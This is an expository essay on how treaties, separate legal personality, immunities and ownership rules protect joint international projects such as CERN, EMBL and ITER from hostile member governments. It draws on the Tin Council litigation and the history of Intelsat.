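# International legal personality and host-state agreements as protection for joint projects

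## How one government's politics can reach a joint project

States that want a laboratory too large or too specialized for any one of them often set up an international organization to build and run it. They create the organization by treaty, and it has its own organs and a legal existence separate from its members. Under international law, the treaty binds the state itself, so a government that takes office later inherits it. For further protection, the founders usually arrange for the organization to own property in its own name, employ its own staff, have some immunity from national courts, and sign an agreement with its host country. These arrangements limit what one member's government, parliament or courts can do to the joint project.

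If an election in one member state brings in a government that wants to stop a shared laboratory, that government can tell its finance ministry to stop paying, its customs officers to hold a shipment and its delegates to vote no. It has no authority over the other members or over the laboratory's director, who answers to a council of all the members. It controls only what its country has not yet transferred to the project. During construction that can be a lot, because much of the money is still unpaid, many parts are still in national factories and some of the staff are still on a national payroll.

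A member is a party to the founding treaty, ordinarily a state. The host state is the state where the project's site is located, and it has ways to influence the project that the other members lack. Entrenchment means making a commitment costly or legally hard for a later government to undo. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, uses a slightly wider definition of an international organization than the one above. Under its draft articles (United Nations, 2011), the founding instrument need not be a treaty as long as international law governs it, and the members can include bodies other than states, as they do in ITER, the fusion project in southern France.

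### CERN, EMBL and ITER

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is the oldest of these laboratories. Twelve states signed the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force on 29 September 1954. CERN's purpose is collaboration in nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It does no work for military requirements and must publish its results or make them generally available. Its seat is in Geneva, but its site extends into France, and CERN's legal service lists separate status agreements with both countries. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, roughly double the original number.

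The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) came two decades later. According to *EMBL*, by Portugal's science agency, FCT, prominent scientists wanted a centre similar to CERN in a field that the United States then dominated. EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012) reproduces the treaty that governments signed at Geneva on 10 May 1973. The laboratory promotes cooperation among European states in fundamental research, and its founders told it to concentrate on work that national institutions do not normally or easily do. Its headquarters are in Heidelberg, and it now has six sites in five countries. EMBL's *Member states* lists 29 members, ten of them founders, and Bulgaria as preparing to accede.

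ITER is the youngest and has the most mixed membership. Its seven members are still the original signatories of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006): China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. They signed it in Paris, and it has been in force since 24 October 2007. They aim to demonstrate that fusion energy for peaceful purposes is scientifically and technologically feasible. The headquarters are at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. France is the host state but not a member. Euratom holds the European seat and the title of Host Party. The treaty has an initial term of 35 years, with the last five for shutting the machine down. Nine American presidential elections fall within that term, which gives an idea of how many changes of government such a project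 has to survive.

### The channels open to a hostile government

Several legal devices limit a member government's power over the laboratory. Legal personality lets the organization own equipment and sign contracts itself. Under all three treaties, staff may not take instructions from any government. Immunity from jurisdiction protects the organization from lawsuits in a state's courts, and immunity from execution protects its property from seizure. Inviolability means officials may not enter the premises or search the archives without the organization's consent. A host-state agreement, the treaty between the organization and the country where it sits, sets how much of that country's law and administration applies on the site.

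The ITER Organization's *Status of Organization* says that its immunities exist "to avoid undue influence from any particular Member". CERN's members described the purpose in less openly political terms in their protocol on privileges and immunities, which the Dutch government published as *Protocol inzake de voorrechten en immuniteiten*. They wanted the organization to perform its functions efficiently and to receive equal treatment in every state that is party to the CERN convention.

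The table lists each channel with the device meant to block it. Where the third column reads "none", the founders have no legal device that stops the order, though they may have attached a penalty to it.

| Channel | Who carries out the order | Device meant to block it | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting contributions | Finance ministry, or parliament through the budget | **None** | No. The debt remains, and the state may lose its vote |
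| Recalling staff | National institutes that lend employees | Direct employment by the organization; ban on instructions | Yes for direct employees, no for people on loan |
| Seizing equipment | Police, bailiffs, tax authorities | Ownership by the organization; immunity from execution; inviolability | Mostly, once the equipment belongs to the organization |
| Withholding equipment not yet delivered | National agency or its contractors | **None** | No |
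| Suing | Government lawyers, before national courts | Immunity from jurisdiction | Mostly, unless the organization gives up its immunity |
| Regulating the site | Licensing and safety authorities of the host state | Host-state agreement | In part |
| Blocking supplies, visas or information | Export-control, customs and immigration officers | **None** | No |
| Voting against the project from inside | The state's delegates on the council | Majority voting | Depends on the decision |
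| Leaving | Foreign ministry, which gives notice | Minimum terms and notice periods | Only for a time |

The protection is strongest for what the organization already holds. Once a magnet belongs to the laboratory and stands in its hall, a member's government has little legal power over it. The protection is much weaker before delivery. This matters at ITER because the members supply many of the components through national bodies, which the treaty calls Domestic Agencies, and a government that wants to hurt the project can tell its agency to delay its deliveries.

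A government can affect a joint project through its contributions in a similar way. At CERN, a state loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed what it owed for the current and preceding years, and EMBL applies much the same rule. Both councils can also expel a member that does not meet its obligations, by a vote of two thirds of all member states. These sanctions are reasonable for a state that has fallen behind and wants to stay, but they would do little to deter a government that wants the laboratory closed.

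The members also kept their border controls. The ITER Agreement does not oblige a member to transfer material, equipment or technology against its own export-control laws. CERN's members have a general duty to help with the exchange of people and scientific information, but each state still applies its own rules on entry and residence. Each may also withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security, and a government acting in bad faith could interpret this exception broadly. Only the host state can regulate the site itself. France keeps part of this power at ITER, which must observe French law on nuclear safety, licensing and several related matters.

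A member government can obstruct a project with its vote, which is easy to overlook because voting doesn't look like an attack. ITER's council must be unanimous to appoint a Director-General, set the total budget for the project's phases, change the members' shares of the cost or admit a new member. One hostile member can hold up any of these decisions for as long as it remains a member. The annual budget is safer because, if the members cannot agree, they decide it by votes weighted according to contributions.

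CERN is harder to obstruct in this way. Appointing a Director-General takes two thirds of all member states, and passing the budget takes two thirds of those voting. EMBL's annual budget needs two thirds of the states present and voting, and those states must also either provide two thirds of the contributions or include every voter but one, so no single state can block it, however large its share. But every state present and voting must agree to EMBL's multi-year spending ceiling. Legal personality and immunity do not protect against an obstructive vote, because the state casts it as a member of the organization.

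The founders of joint projects have slowed withdrawals but have not prevented ordinary members from leaving. A state could not give notice until the treaty had been in force for seven years at CERN, six at EMBL and ten at ITER. All three periods have ended, ITER's in October 2017. The main remaining delay is the notice period. Under all three treaties, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice, so the state remains a member for between one and two years after giving notice.

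CERN and EMBL can also set a minimum period for which states must take part in a programme. At CERN this requires the votes of two thirds of all members. EMBL's council must decide unanimously, so a state that attends and votes cannot be bound against its will. A state that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to the construction cost. Euratom, as ITER's Host Party, has no right to withdraw under the treaty.

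### Protecting the membership and protecting the project

Founders can try to make it hard for later governments to leave a project, or they can try to help the project continue when one does leave. Time locks and exit costs serve the first aim, though rather weakly. Separate legal personality, property and immunities mainly serve the second, so legal status will not keep a reluctant government paying.

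Dissolving these organizations is much harder than withdrawing from them. CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five member states; otherwise, it dissolves only if its members agree. It has 25 members today, so 21 would have to leave to trigger this clause. EMBL's threshold is three, so 27 of its 29 members would have to leave. ITER has no minimum number of members, and its treaty can be ended early only if all seven agree.

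EMBL's founders also worried about politics in the European Molecular Biology Conference, the intergovernmental forum from which the laboratory grew. The conference had its own treaty, signed in 1969, and approved the laboratory in June 1972 under a clause that allowed special projects. The founders wrote a separate treaty for the laboratory and stated in its preamble that they wanted to set the laboratory's terms so that no modification of the 1969 agreement would affect them. Under a later article, the laboratory's treaty remains valid even if the 1969 agreement ends. A vote in the conference therefore cannot change the laboratory's treaty, though the laboratory has a duty to cooperate closely with the conference, and quarrels there could still sour relations.

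Yugoslavia, one of CERN's twelve founders, left in 1961. Spain joined that year, left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. This is decent evidence that a laboratory with its own legal existence can lose a member and carry on. However, these departures were a milder test than losing Switzerland or France would be, because neither Yugoslavia nor Spain hosted the site.

A joint project can also run short of money without reaching the threshold for dissolution. To determine when their treaty could enter into force, EMBL's founders annexed a scale of contributions based on national income. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy accounted for about 82 per cent of it. The shares have changed since then, with 19 more members, but the founding scale still illustrates the problem. When a state leaves, the council has to draw up a new scale, and the remaining members must pay more or run a smaller laboratory.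 Austria, Denmark and Israel, with about 5 per cent of the founding scale between them, would be enough to keep EMBL in existence legally, but they could hardly afford to run it.

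## Separate legal personality

A shareholder cannot sell a company's building, because it belongs to the company. States that set up an international organization want a similar separation between themselves and the organization, and they need it under both international and domestic law. International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name under international law. Domestic legal capacity is the capacity to make contracts, own property and go to court under a state's own law. An organization can have one without the other, and a hostile member has more power over its domestic legal capacity.

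Article 5(1) of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* gives the ITER Organization international legal personality, including the capacity to conclude agreements with states and other international organizations. This allows it to sign a headquarters agreement with France as a party in its own right. Article 5(2) gives it the legal capacity it requires within the members' territories, including the capacity to make contracts, acquire and sell property, obtain licences and start lawsuits. It needs this capacity to order steel from a manufacturer, or to sue if the steel is defective.

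According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), a clause like paragraph 2 is meant to oblige the members to recognize the organization as a legal person under their internal laws. It does not create personality under international law, which an organization can have without any such clause. Italy's Court of Cassation made the same distinction in 1999, in a case about the European University Institute. It found that a treaty clause of this kind, together with the Italian law implementing it, made the institute a legal person only under the domestic law of the states that had signed.

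Six of ITER's seven members repeated both paragraphs in ITER's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*. The United States is not a party to that agreement, so its duty to treat ITER as a legal person comes from the founding treaty. CERN also relies on international personality. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, a presentation by the laboratory's legal service, lists it with immunity and inviolable premises among the elements of CERN's status that guarantee its independence.

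### The United Nations as a legal person

The founders of the United Nations were less explicit than ITER's. Their Charter requires members to give the organization legal capacity in their territories, but it does not settle whether the UN is a person in international law. This became a practical problem in 1948, after what the General Assembly called "tragic events" had befallen people working for the UN. States could certainly bring an international claim against a government responsible for such harm, and the Assembly asked whether the UN could too. Such a claim can consist of a protest, a request for an enquiry, a negotiation or, where the rules allow it, a case before a tribunal.

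In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered whether the UN had international legal personality by looking at what its members had set it up to do. The members had given it organs and special tasks, and had promised to assist it and carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 1946 they had also adopted a convention on its privileges and immunities, which created rights and duties between the UN and each state that signed. The Court found it difficult to see how such a convention could work unless both sides were international persons. It concluded that only a large measure of international personality could explain the functions and rights that the UN was already exercising.

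The judges used the same reasoning to decide which rights the UN had. A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognizes, while an organization has those that its purposes and functions require, whether its founding documents state or imply them. The right to bring claims was one of these, because the UN could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time. The Court added that the UN was not a state, still less a "super-State".

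Two of the Court's points are important for a joint project. The organization can bring a claim against a member that has harmed it, without waiting for all the other members to bring the claim jointly. The member cannot defend itself by arguing that its own national law governs the obligation.

A state outside the UN could still object that it had never agreed to the Charter. The Court answered in one sentence that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with objective personality, meaning personality that holds even against states that have not recognized it. All the judges agreed that the UN could claim against a non-member for damage to the organization itself. Four of the fifteen dissented on claims for harm to the victim, but their dissent applied equally to members and non-members.

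### Organizations with seven or nine members

The Court's statement about non-members may not apply to a small organization. The fifty states that founded the United Nations were most of the world's states in 1945, while a joint project may have only seven or nine members. The Court did not explain how many would have been enough. On a narrow reading, a small joint project is a legal person only for the states that join it or choose to deal with it.

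On the International Law Commission's broader reading, the Court appeared to favour treating an organization's personality as objective wherever it exists, regardless of whether a particular state has recognized it. The Commission's own definition of an international organization sets no minimum number of states. It includes the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and a single state created by agreement, but excludes the Institut du Monde Arabe, which twenty states established as a foundation under French law. On this approach, creating the organization under international law matters more than how many states sign.

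The commission, however, was writing about when an organization is responsible for its own wrongful acts. A rule that lets an outside state hold an organization responsible does not necessarily oblige that state to respect the organization's rights. The commission also acknowledged that it had limited practice to draw on, and that the authority of its articles would depend on how states and organizations received them. An organization of seven or nine states can probably expect outsiders to accept that it exists and can sign agreements, but it should not expect immunities or tax exemptions from states that have not agreed to grant them.

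This also matters when a member leaves, because the departing state becomes an outsider. A hostile government might argue that it no longer has to recognize an organization it has left. The ITER treaty largely prevents this argument by providing that withdrawal does not affect any continuing right, obligation or legal situation that arose for the departing state while it was a member. A state that had dealt with the organization for a decade or more would also have little credibility if it denied that the organization existed.

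### The argument for entrenchment

Founders who rely on legal personality to protect a project from national politics are making an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The organization is a legal person distinct from its members.
2. Its contracts and property are its own.
3. A member's change of law, or its departure, does not alter them.
4. So the project continues.

States can set up a joint project without separate legal personality, as they did with the satellite venture Intelsat in its first years. The International Tin Council did have legal personality, and its collapse is a good test of the argument that this status protects joint projects, even though the council had nothing to do with science.

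The Tin Council, based in London, tried to stabilize the world price of tin. In the 1980s its members were 23 states and the European Economic Community. Its manager bought tin for a buffer stock when the price fell below an agreed floor. The members' treaty provided for 30,000 tonnes financed by governments and another 20,000 financed by borrowing. On 24 October 1985, after trying to hold up a falling price, the council announced that it could not meet its obligations. It owed many millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. One broker, J. H. Rayner, won an arbitration award of about £16 million, which the council did not pay.

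The creditors then sued the member states, arguing that the council was merely a name under which its members traded. Failing that, they argued that the members were liable alongside the council under a general principle of law or a rule of international law, or that the council had signed the contracts as the members' agent. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected all these arguments in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). Lord Templeman, who gave one of the two main opinions, relied on a 1972 British order that gave the council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". The contracts were made by the council, not its members, and in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it.

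### Whether courts treat the organization as a distinct person

The ruling strongly supports the premise that the organization is a distinct person. The creditors had every reason to argue that the council and its members were the same, and Lord Griffiths thought that they had suffered "a grave injustice". Ten barristers addressed the judges over 26 days but could not persuade them to look behind the council to its members. If creditors cannot treat the members as the organization, a member's government will find it hard to claim that some of the organization's property is its own.

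The council's separate existence in English courts depended on the 1972 order. Its founding treaty and headquarters agreement gave it legal personality, but neither was part of English law. Lord Templeman accepted that, without the order, the courts might have treated the council as an unincorporated association, which is a group of members with no separate legal existence. He also pointed out that a government can breach or repudiate a treaty, that Parliament can alter the law, and that the courts must enforce the law as it stands.

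A later British parliament could therefore take away an organization's domestic legal capacity. The United Kingdom would be breaking its treaty, and the organization would still be a legal person in the other member states, but it might be unable to sue or hold property in Britain under its own name. Other countries give treaties more direct effect in their courts, so this weakness varies among members.

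An organization may also have difficulty in the courts of a country that has not joined it. The British government made the Tin Council's order under a section of a 1968 Act that covers only organizations to which the United Kingdom belongs. Any other organization would need a different basis for appearing in an English court, for example to sue a British supplier. English courts do deal with companies formed under foreign law (Lord Templeman's example was a Puerto Rican corporation), so founders can improve their chances by having the host state also make the organization a legal person under the host's own law. But the organization's standing abroad may then depend partly on legislation that the host's parliament can change.

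### Whose contracts and property they are

The Tin Council case also supports the premise that an organization's contracts are its own. This worked against the creditors, but it can help a laboratory. If the ITER Organization orders a component from a Japanese company, Japan's government is not a party to the contract, so a new government in Tokyo cannot cancel it the way a customer could.

The ITER Organization's separate legal personality does not cover every contract on which the project depends. The members' Domestic Agencies also place contracts with suppliers, and because the organization is not a party to these, its separate personality gives it no say in them. Its property likewise includes only what it has already acquired.

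National law can also affect the organization's own contracts. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, ITER's contractual liability depends on the terms of each contract, interpreted under the law that applies to it. This is normally the law of some state. If that state's parliament changes its rules on price increases or excuses for late delivery, this may affect what the organization can demand from its supplier.

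ITER can reduce this risk through its choice of law and forum. Its members' agreement on privileges and immunities allows it to put arbitration clauses in its written contracts, and the clauses must name the governing law and the country where the arbitrators sit. An organization worried about one member's politics would do well to name a country other than that member for both.

### A member's change of law or departure

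A member state's departure does not change the organization's contracts or its ownership of equipment, because the state was never a party to the contracts and did not own the equipment. The state also cannot take back a share of the building.

A change of law is a harder case, and its effect depends on where the organization has its property and business. Under international law the member is still bound by its promises, and the organization has its own claim if the member breaks them. Inside the member's territory, though, officials and judges will usually follow the new statute. A hostile parliament could therefore affect a bank account, a warehouse or a pending lawsuit in its own country, but not equipment in another member state. An organization can limit this damage by keeping little of value in the territory of members it does not trust, except in the host state, where most of its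 property will be.

The organization may also have nowhere to enforce its claim. In 1949 the International Court of Justice noted that a tribunal could hear a claim between states only with their consent, and that the same applied to UN claims against a member. ITER's members have agreed only to consultation and then, if either side asks, mediation by the chair of the ITER Council. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within 60 more, but can only recommend a solution. Arbitration follows only if both sides agree to it. A government that broke its promises could therefore attend the meeting, reject the recommendation and refuse to arbitrate.

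This weakness is common among international organizations. When the International Law Commission wrote its articles on responsibility, it found that organizations and the parties in dispute with them made limited use of courts and arbitrators. The commission has since begun drafting guidelines on settling these disputes. Fife (2026), as chair of its drafting committee, introduced the first twelve in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*. Guidelines may encourage founders to write better dispute clauses, but they cannot make an unwilling state appear before a tribunal. Founders who want a binding procedure have to include it in the treaty while the members are still on good terms.

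### Whether the project continues

Even if all three premises are true, the project may still stop. The Tin Council was a distinct legal person with its own contracts, but it failed because the price of tin fell, without any member having to leave or change its laws. Four years later, the judges still treated it as a legal person, though it had long been unable to pay its debts. The argument also needs the premise that somebody will keep paying, which legal personality does not ensure.

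One creditor tried to get round this by asking the court to appoint a receiver to take over and enforce the council's alleged right to reimbursement from its members. The House of Lords refused because any duty to reimburse the council came from the treaty, and English courts could not enforce a treaty that Parliament had not made part of English law. In any country with this rule, neither a joint laboratory nor its suppliers could use the national courts to make a member pay what it had promised under such a treaty.

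### Who will lend to the organization

Legal separation also protects the members from the project. Under ITER's founding treaty, membership does not make a state liable for the organization's acts, omissions or obligations. This makes joining easier, because a finance ministry can estimate its commitment and need not fear an unlimited bill if the project fails.

Lenders will see this less favourably, because they would be lending to an organization whose income comes from governments that may stop paying, and whose property they may be unable to seize because of its immunities. Lord Templeman thought that anyone who does business with a corporation without guarantees from its members, or adequate security, does so at their own risk. The tin treaty had provided for both, allowing the council to borrow against its tin and members to give guarantees up to a stated amount.

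Neither solution works especially well for a laboratory. Tin has a market price and many buyers, but a half-built fusion machine has almost no buyers, so it is poor security for a loan. Guarantees reintroduce national politics because each government must decide whether to give one. ITER's council must agree unanimously to take a loan, give a guarantee or offer collateral, so a hostile member that has stopped paying could also stop the organization from borrowing to cover the gap.

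One advantage of a guarantee, for founders who worry about later governments, is that the bank is a party to the contract and can sue on it. Under the United Kingdom's State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state has no immunity in proceedings about a commercial transaction it has entered into, so the bank could probably sue in London if a state refused to honour its guarantee of a loan. The state's promise to contribute to the organization's budget is a treaty obligation, which the same court could not enforce unless Parliament had made it part of English law. Lord Griffiths thought the just solution for the Tin Council was for the governments to pay its debts in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but he had to leave that to diplomacy.

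## Who owns the project's assets

Intelsat carried international telephone calls and television by satellite. Governments set it up in August 1964 as a consortium without legal personality, made it a legal person in February 1973, and transferred its business to a private company in July 2001. Because Intelsat ran the same business without legal personality and then with it, it allows a more direct comparison of the two arrangements than most joint projects do.

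### Satellites in undivided shares

Joint ownership was a compromise between the United States and other countries. When the planning began, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. Lyall (1996) recalls in *Privatisation and International Telecommunications Organisations* that the United States might happily have built its own system and let other countries subscribe to it, and that other countries feared it would.

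Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each government either signed a second, commercial agreement or named a telecommunications body to sign it. These signatories owned the satellites, and the ground equipment that controlled them, in undivided shares proportional to what each had paid. A signatory with a 2 per cent share therefore owned 2 per cent of every satellite rather than a satellite of its own. Intelsat owned none of these assets because it had no legal personality.

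The American signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 Act of Congress. All its directors had to be US nationals. The 1964 agreement made Comsat manager of the whole system, under general policies set by a committee. The signatories voted on the committee according to their quotas, meaning their percentage shares of the cost.

Comsat started with 61 per cent of the votes. Ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could make them by itself. On fourteen listed matters, including budgets, the type of satellite and the placing of contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5. Comsat therefore needed partners with 12.5 votes on these matters. The other signatories had only 39 votes between them and could decide nothing without Comsat. The agreement reserved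 up to 17 per cent of the quotas for countries that joined later, but Comsat would have kept just over half even if they had taken all of it.

### The American case for a joint venture

The 1964 terms were temporary, so in February and March 1969 the members, by then 68, met in Washington to negotiate permanent ones. Their legal committee's papers, in *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969), contain an unusually explicit argument about whether a joint project needs to be a legal person.

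The US delegation wanted to keep the joint venture and argued that a consortium can do business through an agent, a concept that virtually all legal systems recognize. Comsat had already signed the contract for the Intelsat IV satellites, and leases of tracking stations in Italy and Australia, on behalf of the other members. The agent did not have to be Comsat, or even a member. If somebody damaged Intelsat's property, local lawyers could sue on behalf of all the owners, who might have to be named in the case but would not have to appear in person.

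The Americans also warned that legal personality would make suppliers nervous. Under the joint venture, the signatories were liable for Intelsat's debts, and one that paid more than its share could recover the excess from the rest. If Intelsat became a legal person, a supplier might have no claim on the signatories, and might refuse to deal with Intelsat unless it kept a large cash reserve. Most of the other delegations in the committee's working group thought this unlikely. They pointed out that European organizations with legal personality, including CERN, had no difficulty finding contractors. Sixteen years later, the Tin Council's creditors found that the American worry was sound, at least for an organization that borrows heavily.

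Tax was a further objection, particularly for Comsat. Some countries might tax Intelsat as a separate company unless they granted it an exemption. Comsat might also lose the right to deduct its share of Intelsat's expenses, including depreciation, from its taxable income.

### The reply from Switzerland and the majority

Switzerland answered within a week. Its delegation argued that a joint venture has no legal existence and so cannot appoint an agent, which meant Comsat could only be the agent of all the signatories. Yet Comsat's contracts named Comsat, acting "on behalf of" Intelsat, rather than the signatories, and nobody had clearly defined the signatories' rights under them. The Swiss said this left sovereign states "in practice dependent on a private corporation controlled by local law".

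The Swiss complained more about control than about wealth. They conceded in their paper that it made no practical difference to the members whether they owned the assets directly or through an organization they financed together. But the form of ownership affected who could act for the property. With 68 owners, a sale needed either 68 signatures or an agent, and the agent was an American company subject to American courts and regulators.

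The committee asked a working group of eight countries to compare the legal forms. Brazil, Chile, West Germany, the Philippines, Switzerland and the United Kingdom signed a report in favour of legal personality. Sweden agreed with its conclusion, and only the United States dissented. The majority argued that without it, Intelsat could not easily own its headquarters. If one of its vehicles injured somebody, the victim would have to sue the owners, many of which were governments with immunity in foreign courts. The majority also noted that a joint venture's identity changes whenever its membership does, while a legal person stays the same. This is probably the report's most useful observation for founders worried about withdrawals.

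The signatories also disagreed about patents and technical data. The American delegation said that each signatory could already acquire title, within its own jurisdiction, to inventions made under Intelsat contracts. If Intelsat became the owner, the signatories would become licensees. Switzerland replied that owning a patent was not the same as having the know-how. Signatories reportedly could not get technical data directly from the contractor but had to request it through one particular signatory, which could involve "a certain amount of censoring".

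The Americans could fairly answer much of this. The consortium had built a working global system in five years, and the US member of the working group said it had met no significant legal deficiencies on the way. The majority complained of confusion over contracts and patents but did not accuse Comsat of abusing its position. They objected mainly to what the arrangement allowed. A joint venture can work well as long as the manager and its home government want it to, but the members had no legal protection of their own if that changed.

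### How shared ownership protects a minority

Undivided shares also had a defender, for a reason the Americans did not stress. The US delegation proposed that the new agreement should replace the old one once two-thirds of the member states, holding at least 80 per cent of the quotas, had accepted it. A member that refused would have a year to change its mind. If it did not, it would receive its net capital plus a reasonable return.

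Sweden objected that this was expropriation. The members owned the satellites in common, and nothing in the 1964 agreement allowed a majority to take a minority's share by vote. The Swedish delegate added that the 80 per cent rule let one party protect its share on its own, by refusing the new terms. He did not name the party, but only Comsat had a quota large enough to do this.

Undivided ownership gives every member an argument for blocking a reorganization it dislikes. This is reassuring for a small member, but it endangers the project if a member becomes hostile, because that government could refuse to release its share of the equipment until the others met its demands. Members lose this leverage when the equipment belongs to an organization with its own legal personality, because they then have a financial claim on the organization but no property right in the equipment.

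A majority of the committee still supported replacement without unanimous consent, but the committee's draft tried to address the Swedish concern by giving the leaver a right to fair compensation. If the leaver and Intelsat could not agree on the amount, the leaver could take the dispute to a neutral arbitration tribunal.

### The settlement of 1973

Switzerland and its allies got the legal form they wanted. Article IV of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) gave Intelsat legal personality, with the capacity to make contracts, own property and go to court. When the agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, the accompanying operating agreement transferred to Intelsat everything the signatories had owned in undivided shares, along with nearly all their joint debts.

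The signatories received a financial interest in exchange. Each signatory's interest was its investment share multiplied by a valuation of the whole system:

*valuation = original cost of the assets − amortization to date − loans and other debts*

The accountants then adjusted this figure if Intelsat had paid its investors too much or too little for the use of their capital. Investment shares generally followed use of the system. Intelsat recalculated them every March, and members settled the changes in money rather than by dividing the satellites. Suppose the valuation was $300 million and a signatory's share of the traffic fell from 3 to 2 per cent. Its investment share would also fall, and the other signatories would pay it $3 million through Intelsat.

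Comsat kept a management contract after the old ownership structure ended. The contract ran until February 1979, the end of the sixth year after the agreement came into force. Under it, Comsat ran Intelsat's operations centre and the technical centre that controlled the spacecraft. A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976 and then supervised Comsat's work. For several years, Intelsat owned the satellites while an American company had custody of them, meaning physical or technical control. The members had accepted a deadline for ending this arrangement, which seems a sensible precaution, because an owner that depends indefinitely on someone else's engineers is still in the position that the Swiss had described.

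A member could now leave Intelsat simply by giving three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived, but its signatory still had to pay its share of the capital for commitments that Intelsat had already authorized, unless the board decided otherwise. Intelsat then paid the signatory a financial settlement from the revenue left after running costs and scheduled repayments to the remaining investors. The United Nations text of the agreement, published in 1981, records an early case, in which the Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December. China joined in August 1977. Ownership of the satellites did not change on either occasion.

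The agreement also gave Intelsat a compulsory way to settle disputes with its members, which ITER lacks. If they could not settle a legal dispute about their rights and obligations under the treaty within a reasonable time, it had to go to a three-person tribunal, whose decision was binding. A member could not stop the case by failing to turn up. If a state left after a case had begun, the tribunal would finish it, but a dispute that arose after the state left could go to the tribunal only with that state's consent.

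### The test of 2001

By the mid-1990s many governments had privatized their telephone monopolies, and private satellite companies were competing for Intelsat's customers. According to Lyall, Intelsat had discussed privatizing its entire operation, although in 1995 it seemed more likely to stay as it was and form subsidiaries.

The US Congress then passed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), or ORBIT Act, which called for Intelsat's privatization by 1 April 2001 and used access to the American market to get it. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, had to restrict or refuse Intelsat's authority to provide many of its services in the United States if it found that the way Intelsat had privatized would harm competition there. Until Intelsat privatized, it could not offer additional services,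 and the US government would oppose its applications for new orbital positions to provide them.

The Act also put pressure on other members. It required the Commerce Department to list the member countries outside the World Trade Organization that did not support the kind of privatization Congress wanted. The regulator could then limit what American carriers paid telephone companies in those countries to connect international calls. A government deciding how to vote at Intelsat therefore also had to consider its telephone revenue.

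Intelsat transferred its assets to a successor company on 18 July 2001, and the signatories received shares in it, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The transfer happened three and a half months after the deadline in the Act.

How much the Act contributed is uncertain. *Shark Attack in Space*, a 2003 Satellite Today column, doubted that it had meaningfully helped secure a competitive privatization and called it a product of "extreme xenophobia". The column is plainly hostile, but Lyall's earlier paper partly supports this doubt by showing that members were already considering privatization five years before the Act. Commercial competition would probably have forced some change anyway, but the Act's detailed conditions and penalties make it hard to believe that American pressure had no effect on the timing or the result.

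More important for a founder, Congress did not need to touch Intelsat's title to any satellite. Separate ownership prevented the United States from taking the satellites or withdrawing its part of them. It could not protect Intelsat from a member that controlled a market Intelsat needed, or stop the members from collectively giving the assets away. Under the 1971 agreement, an amendment approved by the assembly of member states came into force once it was accepted by either two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment shares, or 85 per cent of the states whatever their shares. It then bound the members that had voted against it. Founders who fear this could require unanimity before the organization disposes of its main assets, but a single hostile member could then block even a sensible sale.

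The privatization also revived the Swiss complaint of 1969. The ORBIT Act required Intelsat's successor to be a national corporation or similar body under the laws of the country where it was incorporated, without Intelsat's privileges and immunities. Lyall had warned that incorporation would give one country's courts and politicians control over a system that many others depended on. That country might, for example, order the company to cut off service to a state it was quarrelling with. The treaty required Intelsat to make its service available without discrimination, and for that reason Lyall wanted it to remain an international public utility.

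### ITER's components before delivery

Intelsat's members mostly contributed money, and Intelsat bought what it needed. At first, if bids were comparable, its manager was supposed to spread contracts among the member countries roughly in line with their quotas. The 1971 agreement replaced this rule with open international tenders, which awarded each contract to the bidder offering the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. After 1973, ownership of a satellite could therefore pass directly from its manufacturer to Intelsat, without any member owning it first.

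Under Article 8 of the ITER Agreement, by contrast, members contribute partly in cash and partly in kind, by supplying components, materials and services to agreed specifications. Each member normally does this through its Domestic Agency. Governments like this arrangement because the money goes to their own industry and their engineers learn to build the technology.

The drawback is that a government can hold up deliveries through its agency. While a component is in production, the ITER Organization has only the member's promise to deliver it. A government that cancelled the order or put the finished part in a warehouse would break the treaty, but the organization cannot send staff to collect a part it does not yet own.

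Transferring ownership earlier would help somewhat. The members of a future project could agree that ownership of each component passes to the organization in stages as the factory builds it, so that a government that seized the component would be taking international property. The organization would then probably bear more of the risk of loss by fire or shipwreck, and it would need insurance. The component would still be in the territory of the member where it was built, subject to that member's customs and export controls. Early ownership therefore strengthens the organization's legal claim more than its practical position, and founders who are worried about one member would do better not to make that member the only supplier of anything essential.

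### ITER's inventions and know-how

If a member stops supplying a component, the others will need the designs to have somebody else make it. Article 10 of the ITER Agreement commits the organization and its members to sharing the information and intellectual property they generate as widely as is appropriate. An annex sets out who owns this information and intellectual property.

A member, Domestic Agency or company that makes an invention while working on ITER is entitled to own it. The ITER Organization owns the inventions it makes. In both cases the owner must license the invention to the members, and members must also license theirs to the organization. The licence is irrevocable and royalty-free for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, a member must offer the other members a licence on equal terms but may charge for it.

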